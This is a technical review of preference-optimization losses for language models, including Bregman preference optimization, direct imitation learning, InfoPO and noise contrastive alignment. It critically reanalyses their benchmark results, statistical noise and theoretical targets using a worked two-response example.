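| BPO, Basu | 51.0 | 75.5 | 2.803 | 0.141 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.901 | 0.151 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.908 | 0.139 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.010 | 0.132 |

SBA has the highest win rates, and its entropy is 7.5% above DPO's. It is the only loss in the table that beats DPO on every measure, including the share of distinct words in a response (0.340 compared with 0.336). The other BPO losses gain less. KLIEP ties DPO on both win rates, and LSIF's 2-point gain in win rate against preferred responses is four judgments out of 200.

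Kim and colleagues stress the combination of quality and diversity. All four f-PO losses have higher win rates than DPO against the preferred responses, but their entropy is 10% to 18% lower than DPO's. The f-DPO losses seem to trade quality against diversity, with forward KL and chi-squared at the two extremes.

Part of the f-DPO pattern probably comes from using the same β for every penalty. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under forward KL is much closer to the reference policy than under the ordinary penalty, and the trained model's win rate and entropy did stay close to their starting values. A smaller β might have given a better balance. The BPO losses don't have this problem, because they share DPO's optimal policy at any given β.

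### The lambda sweep

With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 5 points, or about 3.5 if GPT-4's two judgments on each prompt are independent. The standard error of the difference between two methods is roughly 5 to 7 points, or somewhat less if both are tested on the same prompts. SBA's 8.5-point lead over DPO, which amounts to 17 of 200 judgments, is suggestive, but two equally good methods could differ by that much by chance.

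The headline SBA score also comes from the best of eight values of λ. The sweep lists win rates against preferred responses for SBA and the unscaled Basu loss, which differ only by a constant factor at any given λ.

| λ | Basu gradient divided by SBA gradient | Basu (%) | SBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.4 | 51.0 | – |
| −0.5 | 2 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| 0 (KLIEP) | 4 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 50.5 | 52.5 |
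| 1 (LSIF) | 8 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| 1.2 | 8.8 | failed | 57.0 |
| 1.5 | 10 | failed | 53.5 |
| 2 | 12 | failed | 47.0 |
| 3 | 16 | failed | 46.0 |

The eight SBA scores average 51.8%, and the best is 5.3 points above that. If all eight settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 3.5 to 5 points, we would expect the best to beat the average by 5 to 7 points by chance. Kim and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set, so they may well have picked λ on the same prompts that produced the headline score.

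The scores rise fairly steadily to a peak near λ = 1 and then fall, which is some evidence of a real effect, since pure noise would scatter them. Kim and colleagues found a similar peak on their other measures. They attribute the improvement to the extra weight that a larger λ gives to confident pairs, which also spreads the reward margins more widely. At λ = 1.2, a pair's weight keeps growing with the model's confidence until the model ratio reaches the lower limit of 0.01, so some of the benefit may depend on the choice of that limit.

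The best λ for the ordinary ratio doesn't carry over to other ratios. Kim and colleagues combined SBA with the model ratios of two f-DPO penalties, using a λ of 0.5 for Jensen-Shannon and 0 for forward KL, and reported improvements on nine of ten measures. For Jensen-Shannon, the win rate against preferred responses rose from 52.0% with the logistic loss to 55.0% with SBA. For forward KL, it rose from 34.5% to 39.5%. At λ = 1, which is nearly the best setting for the ordinary ratio, the win rates were 48.5% and 31.5%, both lower than with the logistic loss. SBA beat the logistic loss in five of the eight combinations they tried.

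### Equal losses with unequal scores

Basu and SBA differ by 6 points at λ = 1, which is odd because one loss is just 8 times the other. The KLIEP and LSIF rows of the main results are the Basu losses at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the finding that KLIEP ties DPO also depends on the constant factor. The KLIEP loss scored 53.5% when divided by 4.

The optimizer should have removed most of this difference, because RMSprop largely cancels a constant factor in the loss.

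Gradient clipping could change that. Many training programs shrink a batch's gradient whenever its norm exceeds a fixed limit, before passing it to the optimizer. If the limit is 10 and two batches have gradient norms of 2 and 8, neither is clipped, and the second batch counts four times as much as the first. Multiplying the loss by 8 raises the norms to 16 and 64. Clipping then shrinks both to 10, so the two batches count equally, and RMSprop can't restore the original proportions.

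Limits on gradient norms can easily matter in practice. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured DPO gradients on Llama-3-8B before clipping and found an average norm of about 30 in the first 83 steps and 90 afterwards. Kim and colleagues don't report a limit, so it's hard to say how much clipping contributed to their results.

Noise alone may explain this. If the constant really has no effect, the two columns contain four pairs of repeat runs, which differ by 1, 5, 2 and 6 points. These differences imply an error of about 3 points in each score, including random variation in training. SBA's lead over DPO would then be about two standard errors, without correcting for the selection of the best λ.

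If the constant does affect the results, the learning rate suits some of these losses better than others. DPO might then also improve with a different learning rate, and the comparison would partly measure tuning. Repeating the LSIF, SBA and DPO runs with several random seeds and learning rates would distinguish these explanations and require only modest compute.

### Summarization

The summarization test used a public GPT-J model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Kim and colleagues trained it for one epoch on 93,000 TL;DR comparisons with β = 0.5. They compared DPO with the method from each family that did best in the dialogue test. The results below use a sampling temperature of 0.25.

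| Method | Win rate against preferred summaries (%) | Win rate against starting model (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 63.0 | 0.276 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 46.0 | 60.5 | 0.258 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.5 | 70.5 | 0.302 |
| BPO, SBA | 61.0 | 71.0 | 0.318 |

BPO's 14-point lead over DPO against preferred summaries is the largest gain in the paper, and at 2 to 3 standard errors it is hard to attribute to sampling noise. BPO also led at every other temperature tested. Its lead over f-PO is less clear, at 8.5 points against preferred summaries but only one judgment against the starting model.

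This result doesn't fit the explanation based on confident pairs. The summarization run used λ = −0.5, which gives those pairs only slightly more weight than DPO does until the model is very confident. The same setting scored 48.0% in the dialogue test, half a point below DPO. Either the best λ depends heavily on the task, or one of the two results is misleading.

GPT-4's conflicting reasons for choosing between summaries add some uncertainty to the win rates. In one printed example, a post about a police officer asking to come in at 1 a.m., GPT-4 chose the dataset's summary over DPO's because it was more concise, then chose BPO's over the same dataset summary because it was more detailed. The choices may still be right, since BPO's summary included the writer's legal question and DPO's left it out. However, unlike AlpacaEval 2's main score, these win rates are not corrected for length.

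BPO's 61% also isn't directly comparable to the 61% that Rafailov and colleagues reported for DPO in 2023, because they compared DPO's summaries with human-written ones, while BPO's were compared with the summaries that annotators preferred in the comparison data.

### Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Kim and colleagues evaluated the larger models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Only the prompts in the Llama training data come from UltraFeedback. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026), which uses the same training data, describes about 60,000 examples in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. GPT-4 therefore graded the final models but didn't label these training pairs.

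| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| IPO | 46.8 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | 48.0 | 45.8 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| BPO on SimPO's ratio | 55.9 | 51.5 | 38.0 |

The BPO model beats SimPO by 2.2 points with length control and 4.0 without it, and by 1.5 points on Arena-Hard. The gain without length control is larger partly because BPO's responses are about 6% longer. Kim and colleagues trained only the BPO model and copied the other scores from the SimPO paper.

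BPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 has a reported standard deviation of 1.5 points. If SimPO's is similar, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 2.1 points, or less if the two models tend to win on the same instructions. BPO's length-controlled gain over SimPO is then about one standard error, and its raw gain is almost two. On Arena-Hard, BPO's 95% confidence interval runs from 35.5% to 39.7%, which includes SimPO's 36.5% and IPO's 36.6%. None of these figures include the variation between training runs.

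This experiment also provides little evidence about density ratios between the optimal policy and the reference. It uses SimPO's length-normalized score, which contains no reference policy, and sets λ = −0.5, which makes SBA an exponential loss. In effect, it compares a clipped exponential loss with a logistic loss on the same score.

The change of loss also removes most of the effect of SimPO's target margin, γ. That could matter because SimPO is sensitive to γ. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B with different settings and found that γ had an especially strong effect on SimPO's scores on MT-Bench, another model-judged chat benchmark.

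f-PO offers a point of comparison. *f-PO* reports better results than existing methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In the scores that Kim and colleagues collected, f-PO trained on top of an earlier SimPO setup reaches 45.3% with length control, compared with 44.7% for that version of SimPO. On Arena-Hard it scores 33.5%, slightly below SimPO's 33.8%. BPO's gains over its own SimPO baseline are larger, but still close to the noise.

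### Mistral-7B

The theory applies most directly to the Mistral chat test, in which BPO uses DPO's ordinary model ratio with its reference policy. Replacing the logistic loss with SBA at λ = −0.5 raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 19.1%. The standard deviations on this model are about 1 point, so the gain is roughly two and a half standard errors. This is better evidence for BPO than the Llama result of 55.9%, which the abstract reports.

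The DPO score again comes from the SimPO paper, while Kim and colleagues chose a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ for their own run, which weakens the comparison. A DPO run with those settings would show how much of the 4-point difference comes from the loss.

Such details can have large effects on this model. Liao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO at several values of β. The training curves and validation results looked similar, but MT-Bench scores varied sharply. A β of 0.01 scored relatively well, while the other values scored much lower, some below the model before preference training.

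With SimPO's ratio, BPO raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 21.4% to 23.7%. The raw win rate (20.8% to 20.9%) and the Arena-Hard score (16.6% to 16.9%) barely changed. BPO's responses were about 7% shorter here, and the length correction favors shorter responses when the raw win rate is the same. This run mixed the SBA and logistic losses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of SBA.

### Reruns and the 2025 record

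SimPO's scores vary between independent runs. Its published length-controlled score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the ArmoRM data is 53.7%. Li and Xu retrained it with the same parameters and got 51.9%, while *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports 55.6% from its own tuned SimPO run. The three scores span 3.7 points, more than the 2.2-point gap between BPO and SimPO. Li and Xu estimate the combined error from training and evaluation at about ±2.5 points.

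DPO varies just as much, scoring 48.2% in the results Kim and colleagues copied and 51.9% in *AlphaDPO*. Differences in evaluation alone can explain some of this gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public model used as the baseline without further training, scores 26.0% in one set of results and 24.0% in the other.

Results are more stable on an older version of the training data, where three papers report SimPO scores of 44.7%, 43.8% and 44.0%. Switching from that version to the ArmoRM labels raised SimPO's published score by 9 points, whereas replacing SimPO's loss with BPO added about 2.

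*AlphaDPO* reported a length-controlled score of 58.7% on Llama-3-8B before Kim and colleagues reported 55.9% for BPO, using the same base model and the same ArmoRM-labeled data. Kim and colleagues describe their score as, to the best of their knowledge, the highest for any model built on Llama-3-8B, and their NeurIPS abstract repeats the claim. AlphaDPO keeps the logistic loss but adjusts SimPO's target margin for each pair according to how far the policy has moved from the reference. Its length-controlled score is 3.1 points above that of its own SimPO run, while BPO's is 2.2 points above that of the published SimPO run. BPO scores higher on Arena-Hard, with 38.0% compared with AlphaDPO's 35.7%, although SimPO's score there also differs between the two papers, at 36.5% in BPO's and 33.6% in AlphaDPO's.

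AlphaDPO's lead has not held up everywhere either. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Sun (2026) trained models with several methods on the older Llama data. AlphaDPO scored 41.5%, about level with DPO (41.8%) and behind SimPO (44.0%). In its original paper, AlphaDPO scored 46.6% on an older setup and led SimPO by almost 3 points. On Gemma-2-9B, Sun found AlphaDPO 1.8 points ahead of SimPO. Sun's new method, which adds a penalty on the reference model's most likely answer, came first on both models.

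No one seems to have run a comparable check on BPO's Llama score. Later work such as *TokenRatio* (2026), which matches ratios token by token, uses BPO as a baseline, but in different experimental setups. SimPO's and AlphaDPO's scores changed so much when other people trained them that a rerun of BPO could plausibly score above or below SimPO.

### How well the benchmarks separate close methods

AlpacaEval 2 generally ranks models well. Li and Xu cite a rank correlation of 0.98 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. But that correlation is across models of very different quality, so it doesn't show that the benchmark can order two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model whose scores differ by a couple of points.

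Changing the judge can reverse such a ranking. Li and Xu compared SimPO with their own method, UIDPO, which rewards responses that spread information in a particular pattern. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO led by 51.9% to 49.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, UIDPO led by 63.2% to 60.8%. The starting model's score also rose from 26.0% to 45.8% under the second judge, so scores from different judges aren't comparable, and UIDPO's 63.2% can't be ranked above AlphaDPO's 58.7%.

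The standard AlpacaEval 2 setup may not use the best available judge. *ConfPO* (2025) replaces the SimPO paper's GPT-4 Turbo configuration with one that agrees better with human judgments. Kim and colleagues used the SimPO configuration, which keeps their scores comparable with earlier ones.

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 often give conflicting results. In the scores Kim and colleagues collected, IPO is 6.9 points behind SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but level with it on Arena-Hard. The conflict is stronger in *AlphaDPO*'s results on the same base model, where IPO trails SimPO by 15 points on AlpacaEval 2 (40.6% compared with 55.6%) but leads it on Arena-Hard (34.9% compared with 33.6%). Correcting for style increases IPO's Arena-Hard lead to 2.6 points.

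Tuning for one benchmark can also lower the score on the other. As AlphaDPO's main parameter increases, its AlpacaEval 2 score keeps rising, while its style-corrected Arena-Hard score rises and then falls. With BPO, the Llama model improved on both benchmarks using a single λ, which is mildly encouraging, but each improvement is small enough that a second training run could erase it.

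## Direct imitation learning: estimating the ratio of chosen responses to the reference

Direct imitation learning (DIL), which Xiao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, estimates a ratio for each response separately, whereas Bregman preference optimization estimates the odds within a pair. The ratio is the response's probability among the chosen responses divided by its probability under the reference policy. DIL uses the policy's own ratio to the reference as its estimate, so a perfect fit would make the policy identical to the chosen distribution. In the running example, the target ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the target policy is (0.8, 0.2).

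### Reward learning as imitation

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrated behavior. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF already does this, with the chosen responses as the demonstrations. For any reward r, the optimal policy at β = 1 is

p_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r(y))].

Fitting it to the chosen responses by maximum likelihood means minimizing

−E_chosen[r(y)] + log Z.

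Z is an average over the reference policy, but a preference dataset has only two responses per prompt. If we treat the reference as half chosen and half rejected responses, we can estimate Z as ½[exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l))]. The loss for a pair is then −log σ(r(w) − r(l)) − log 2, which is the usual reward-model loss up to a constant. Minimizing it trains p_r to imitate the chosen responses, and the second stage of RLHF then moves the policy toward p_r.

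*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out the step with Z in more detail. It fits a probability model to samples from the optimal policy and estimates the model's normalizing constant from one of these samples plus M samples from a proposal distribution. With M = 1, this gives the DPO loss, and the rejected response is a sample for estimating Z. Since the gradient of log Z is an average over the model's own distribution, the paper recommends rejected responses that score highly under the current model. Its method, MC-PO, picks the rejected response from several candidates with probability proportional to (π/π_ref)^β, and did better than existing methods on alignment benchmarks.

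The half-and-half assumption is reasonable when both responses come from the reference policy, but estimating Z from two samples can still change the result. It doesn't in the running example, because every pair contains both A and B. If annotators instead compare two independent draws from the reference, the chosen distribution is (0.65, 0.35), and maximum likelihood with the exact Z would reproduce it. The reward-model loss still gives odds of 4 to 1, or (0.8, 0.2). RLHF therefore imitates the chosen responses only approximately, and how closely depends on how the dataset pairs responses.

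### From a reverse KL to a loss for each pair

DIL drops the reward model and minimizes KL(π ‖ p_chosen), the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the chosen distribution. Introducing π_ref into the logarithm turns this into

maximize E_π[log(p_chosen(y)/π_ref(y))] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the RLHF objective at β = 1, with the log density ratio as the reward: 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. One could estimate the ratio first and then run reinforcement learning on it. Xiao and colleagues take a shortcut. At the optimum, the policy's ratio to the reference equals the density ratio, so they put u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) directly into the Bregman loss for ratio estimation:

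E_ref[h'(u)u − h(u)] − E_chosen[h'(u)].

The first average requires samples from the reference policy. DIL uses the rejected responses instead, which gives a loss for each pair. The table also shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the two log probabilities.

| Loss | Loss for one pair | Push up on log π(w) | Push down on log π(l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF | ½u_l² − u_w | u_w | u_l² |
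| UKL | u_l − log u_w | 1 | u_l |
| Logistic | log(1 + 1/u_w) + log(1 + u_l) | 1/(1 + u_w) | u_l/(1 + u_l) |

DPO always gives the chosen and rejected responses equal weight in the gradient. Under the DIL losses, the weight on the rejected response shrinks as that response becomes unlikely. Once u_l has fallen to 0.01, the weight is 0.01 under UKL and 0.0001 under LSIF. This helps keep the chosen response, which often shares tokens with the rejected one, from losing probability along with it.

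LSIF has a different weakness. The gradient that raises the chosen response's probability grows in proportion to u_w, a ratio of whole-response probabilities, so a rise of 10 in the response's log probability makes the gradient about 22,000 times as strong. Kato and Teshima found the same problem, which they call train-loss hacking, in ordinary ratio estimation.

In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) also derive the UKL loss, but by maximizing Nguyen and colleagues' lower bound on the mutual information between responses and preference labels. They attribute the falling likelihoods under DPO to a gradient term for the rejected response, ∇π/π, which they say becomes extremely large as π approaches zero. But ∇π/π is the gradient of log π, and a small probability doesn't by itself make that large. The better explanation is the relative weight of the log-probability gradients for the chosen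 and rejected responses, which is 1 to 1 under DPO and 1 to u_l under UKL.

The UKL loss is also closer to supervised fine-tuning than either derivation suggests. With true reference samples, its first term is

E_ref[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = Σ π(y) = 1,

whatever the policy. Only −E_chosen[log u] is left, and minimizing it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. That minimizes the forward KL divergence, from the chosen distribution to the policy, rather than the reverse one DIL started with. The difference disappears if the policy can match the chosen distribution exactly. Otherwise, forward KL favors covering all the chosen responses and reverse KL favors concentrating on some of them. *InfoPO* includes a theorem that the loss minimizes the reverse KL and so encourages concentration, but the sum above shows that this can't be right for a policy too limited to match the target.

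### DPO as contrastive ratio estimation

Contrastive estimation trains a model to distinguish samples of one distribution from samples of another. In the InfoNCE version, the model is given one sample from a target distribution and several from a proposal distribution, and must identify the target sample. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced this loss, shows that the score that minimizes it is proportional to the ratio of the target density to the proposal density, regardless of the number of proposal samples. *InfoPO* applies this to preferences. If the chosen response is the target sample, the rejected response is the only proposal sample, and the score is (π/π_ref)^β, then InfoNCE is exactly the DPO loss.

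InfoNCE determines the ratio only up to a constant factor, so scores of 1.6 and 0.4 fit as well as 0.8 and 0.2. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) removes this ambiguity by adding an extra class that serves as a fixed reference. Because of the same ambiguity, the DPO loss doesn't change when the policy's probabilities for the two responses fall from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.1). The LSIF loss, computed with true reference samples, rises from −0.68 to −0.51, so DIL would discourage this change.

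The contrastive reading also suggests what DPO does when the rejected responses don't come from the reference policy. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, the score estimates the ratio between those two, and the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) × [p_chosen(y)/p_rejected(y)]^(1/β).

This policy starts from the reference and moves in the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses. It may end up far from the chosen responses.

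Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three sections lowered this to 4.4. DPO training that preferred three sections over two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. A model that imitated the chosen responses would have produced about three. The formula at least predicts an increase. If the section counts of the original model, the chosen responses and the rejected responses followed normal distributions with equal variance, the predicted increase in the model's average would be 1/β, or ten sections at β = 0.1.

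The same thing happened with response quality. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to remove all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Its average score over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, but rose slightly to 64.5 with DPO. I think this is good evidence against reading DPO as imitation of the chosen responses. It is also a warning for DIL, especially the UKL version, because DIL does aim at the chosen distribution. DIL makes most sense when the chosen responses are better than what the model already produces.

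### Rejected responses in place of reference samples

The weakest step in DIL is the use of rejected responses as reference samples. In the running example, A makes up half of the reference distribution but only 20% of the rejected responses. We can calculate what this does to the policy. Let a be the policy's probability of A, and let B have the rest, so that u is 2a for A and 2(1 − a) for B. With true reference samples, the average loss is lowest at a = 0.8 for every h. With rejected samples, the average LSIF loss becomes

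0.4a² + 1.6(1 − a)² − 1.2a − 0.4,

which is lowest at a = 1.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the policy stops at (1, 0) and never produces B. The table repeats the calculation for all three losses and other preference rates. These figures follow from the formulas alone and are not experimental results from Xiao and colleagues.

| How often annotators prefer A | Policy's probability of A: true reference samples, any h | Rejected samples, LSIF | Rejected samples, UKL | Rejected samples, logistic |
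|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

All three losses now overshoot. Their target is the ratio of chosen to rejected responses, which is 4 for A and 0.25 for B. Multiplying the reference by these ratios would give probabilities of 2 and 0.125, which no policy can have, so each choice of h gives a different optimum even with unlimited data. Under LSIF, the policy becomes deterministic once annotators prefer A in 75% of comparisons.

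The overshoot isn't necessarily harmful, since it favors the response people prefer. It is also the only thing that distinguishes UKL from supervised fine-tuning. With rejected samples, the term that used to equal 1 becomes the policy's average of p_rejected/π_ref, which adds a penalty of 0.4 for producing A and 1.6 for producing B. If the approximation were exact, both penalties would be 1 and the rejected responses would have no effect on average.

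The approximation also conflicts with the earlier argument about reward learning. If the reference is an equal mixture of the chosen and rejected distributions, and the rejected distribution equals the reference, then the chosen distribution does too, leaving nothing to learn.

Real datasets don't satisfy the assumption well either. The responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of other models. *InfoPO* includes a test that is closer to on-policy, in which the fine-tuned model writes five responses per prompt and a ranking model picks the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. All five come from the reference, but the worst of five is not a typical draw from it. If the ranking model always preferred A in the running example, A would be the rejected response only when all five draws were A. That happens about 3% of the time, whereas a single draw from the reference is A 50% of the time.

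There are two ways around the problem. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, estimates the ratio of demonstrations to samples from the current model, which a developer can always generate. The second way, which takes less computation, is to apply the half-and-half assumption and average the reference term over both responses in the pair. In the running example, this restores (0.8, 0.2) for every h.

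### Noise contrastive alignment

That second option already existed for the logistic loss. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes two methods for datasets that score every response, such as UltraFeedback. InfoNCA trains the policy to identify which of K responses came from the optimal policy, using the scores as soft labels. It reduces to DPO when there are only two responses and the soft labels are replaced by a single winner. NCA considers one response at a time and predicts whether it came from the optimal policy or the reference.

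For a preference pair at β = 1, the NCA loss is

log(1 + 1/u_w) + ½ log(1 + u_w) + ½ log(1 + u_l).

This is DIL's logistic loss with the reference average taken over both responses. It appeared a year before DIL, and its minimum in the running example is at the true chosen distribution. The extra term keeps the loss from pushing up the chosen response's probability without limit when a pair has only one label. The loss raises log π(w) when u_w is below 2 and lowers it when u_w is above 2, because a distribution can be at most twice as large as a mixture that gives it half the weight.

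In practice, Chen and colleagues raise u to the power β, as DPO does. This loosens the limit on the chosen response's log probability, which can rise by up to 6.9 at β = 0.1. It also changes the target, so the policy in the running example would favor A by about 19,000 to 1, compared with about a million to 1 under DPO.

Both methods have a known optimum, but only NCA controls absolute probabilities. In the experiments, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. The difference mattered most on reasoning data. Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks.

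| Model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Almost all of NCA's lead on the smaller model comes from three sets of arithmetic word problems, where it scores 20 to 31 points above DPO. On HumanEval, a coding test, NCA scores 26.8, below both DPO (31.7) and the starting model (28.1). The main finding on the larger model is that DPO made performance worse, while NCA did not.

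For general chat, the two methods were closer. With all four UltraFeedback responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench and NCA 7.52, compared with 7.34 for DPO trained on one pair per prompt. Human judges preferred NCA to DPO in 59.4% of comparisons. But they also preferred a DPO model trained on the best response paired with each of the other three to the one-pair version in 58.1% of comparisons, so much of NCA's advantage may come from the extra data. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for math and code, where the chosen response is often the correct answer and staying close to it matters more.

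### Results on UltraFeedback, summarization and dialogue

Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested them on tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests. They also measured win rates on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH. They report that DIL outperforms existing methods overall and that the likelihood of chosen responses falls less under DIL than under DPO.

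On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the Mistral model scored 32.19 with DIL and 36.58 with KTO, which learns from responses labeled individually as good or bad. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of the difference is below 2 points, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

*InfoPO* tests the UKL loss on the same two models and adds AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, ARC | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 |
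|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.76 | 61.26 | 12.5 | 38.67 | 15.5 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 55.38 | 8.9 | 48.82 | 13.7 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 57.00 | 8.9 | 46.93 | 8.1 |
| SimPO | 22.21 | 62.63 | 20.8 | 31.54 | 20.3 |
| InfoPO (UKL) | 32.07 | 62.29 | 21.6 | 49.13 | 26.6 |

InfoPO beats DPO by more than 10 points on GSM8K for both models. CPO, which adds a supervised term on the chosen responses to a contrastive loss, gets most of the same gain. This is consistent with the supervised part of UKL being responsible. But CPO does badly on AlpacaEval 2, and SimPO does badly on GSM8K. The best argument for the UKL loss is that it scores near the top on both benchmarks.

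*InfoPO* reports an improvement of over 12% for Mistral on MATH, a harder set of problems, but the score rose only from 2.49 to 2.79 out of 100. The AlpacaEval 2 scores appear not to be corrected for length, because SimPO's 20.8 on Mistral matches its published raw win rate rather than its length-controlled rate of 21.4. Longer answers could therefore explain part of InfoPO's 6-point lead over SimPO on Llama.

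On the smaller Pythia-2.8B model, with GPT-4 as judge, InfoPO's outputs beat the preferred summaries in TL;DR 60.1% of the time, compared with 58.9% for CPO and 57.6% for DPO. On Anthropic-HH, the rates were 64.9% for InfoPO, 63.4% for CPO and 59.4% for DPO. DPO's rate on Anthropic-HH is 11 points higher than in Kim and colleagues' dialogue test, so we can't use the two sets of results to rank BPO against DIL.

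The on-policy test gave similar results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 69.75 on GSM8K with InfoPO, 67.40 with CPO and 49.81 with DPO. On MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning, the four methods scored within 0.6 points of each other.

According to the captions of the training curves in *InfoPO*, the likelihood of the chosen responses declines less than under DPO. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that the method prevents them from becoming less likely. A smaller decline is also what we would expect from the loss. At the start of training u_l is 1, so UKL pushes the rejected response down as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. The downward push fades only later.

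### A test on agent tasks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group, tested DIL in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*. Their agents do household chores in ALFWorld, a simulated home, and run experiments in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. The chosen responses are expert runs, and the rejected ones are failed runs by the fine-tuned model that serves as the reference. The baseline, ETO, applies DPO to such pairs. The scores are average rewards for Qwen2.5-7B over five training runs. "Unseen" tasks involve new variations such as unfamiliar objects.

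| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| ETO (DPO) | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| DIL | 73.6 | 88.8 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| UKL ratio loss without turn weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |

DIL beats DPO on three of the four test sets, by 0.9 to 2.8 points, and trails it on the first. The last row is the paper's own method without the weights it gives to different turns of a run. This ablation should be nearly the same as DIL with UKL, yet it scores 1.4 points higher on the first test set. Since near-identical methods can differ by that much, only the 2- to 3-point leads over DPO provide much evidence that DIL is better.

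Zhao and colleagues also assume that rejected responses are samples from the reference. Here the reference policy does produce them, but only its failures enter the dataset. The policy already earns 84% of the available reward on unseen ALFWorld tasks, so failures are probably a small and unusual part of its output. The UKL loss still worked reasonably well, perhaps because its supervised term trained the model on expert runs.

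## Learning from unpaired labels: direct and relative density ratio optimization

Users of a deployed model often give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response without seeing an alternative. This feedback produces two unpaired collections of responses, one good and one bad. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO; Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) trains a policy on such data by estimating the ratio between the two distributions, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

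In the running example, annotators now rate responses from the 50/50 reference policy one at a time instead of comparing A with B. They approve 80% of the A's and 20% of the B's, so half of all responses are good. The good distribution is then (0.8, 0.2), and the bad distribution is (0.2, 0.8).

### KTO and BCO

Two earlier methods also learn from single labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let s = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], and let z be the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. The KTO loss is

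λ_D [1 − σ(β(s − z))] for a good response and λ_U [1 − σ(β(z − s))] for a bad one.

Computing z exactly would require new samples from the policy. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero.

KTO moves the policy toward the majority preference. In the example, four of every five labels on A push its probability up and one pushes it down with equal strength, so the policy moves toward (1, 0). Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because, when preferences conflict and the reference strongly favors the less popular response, DPO's optimal policy can still favor that response, while KTO's update moves toward the more popular one.

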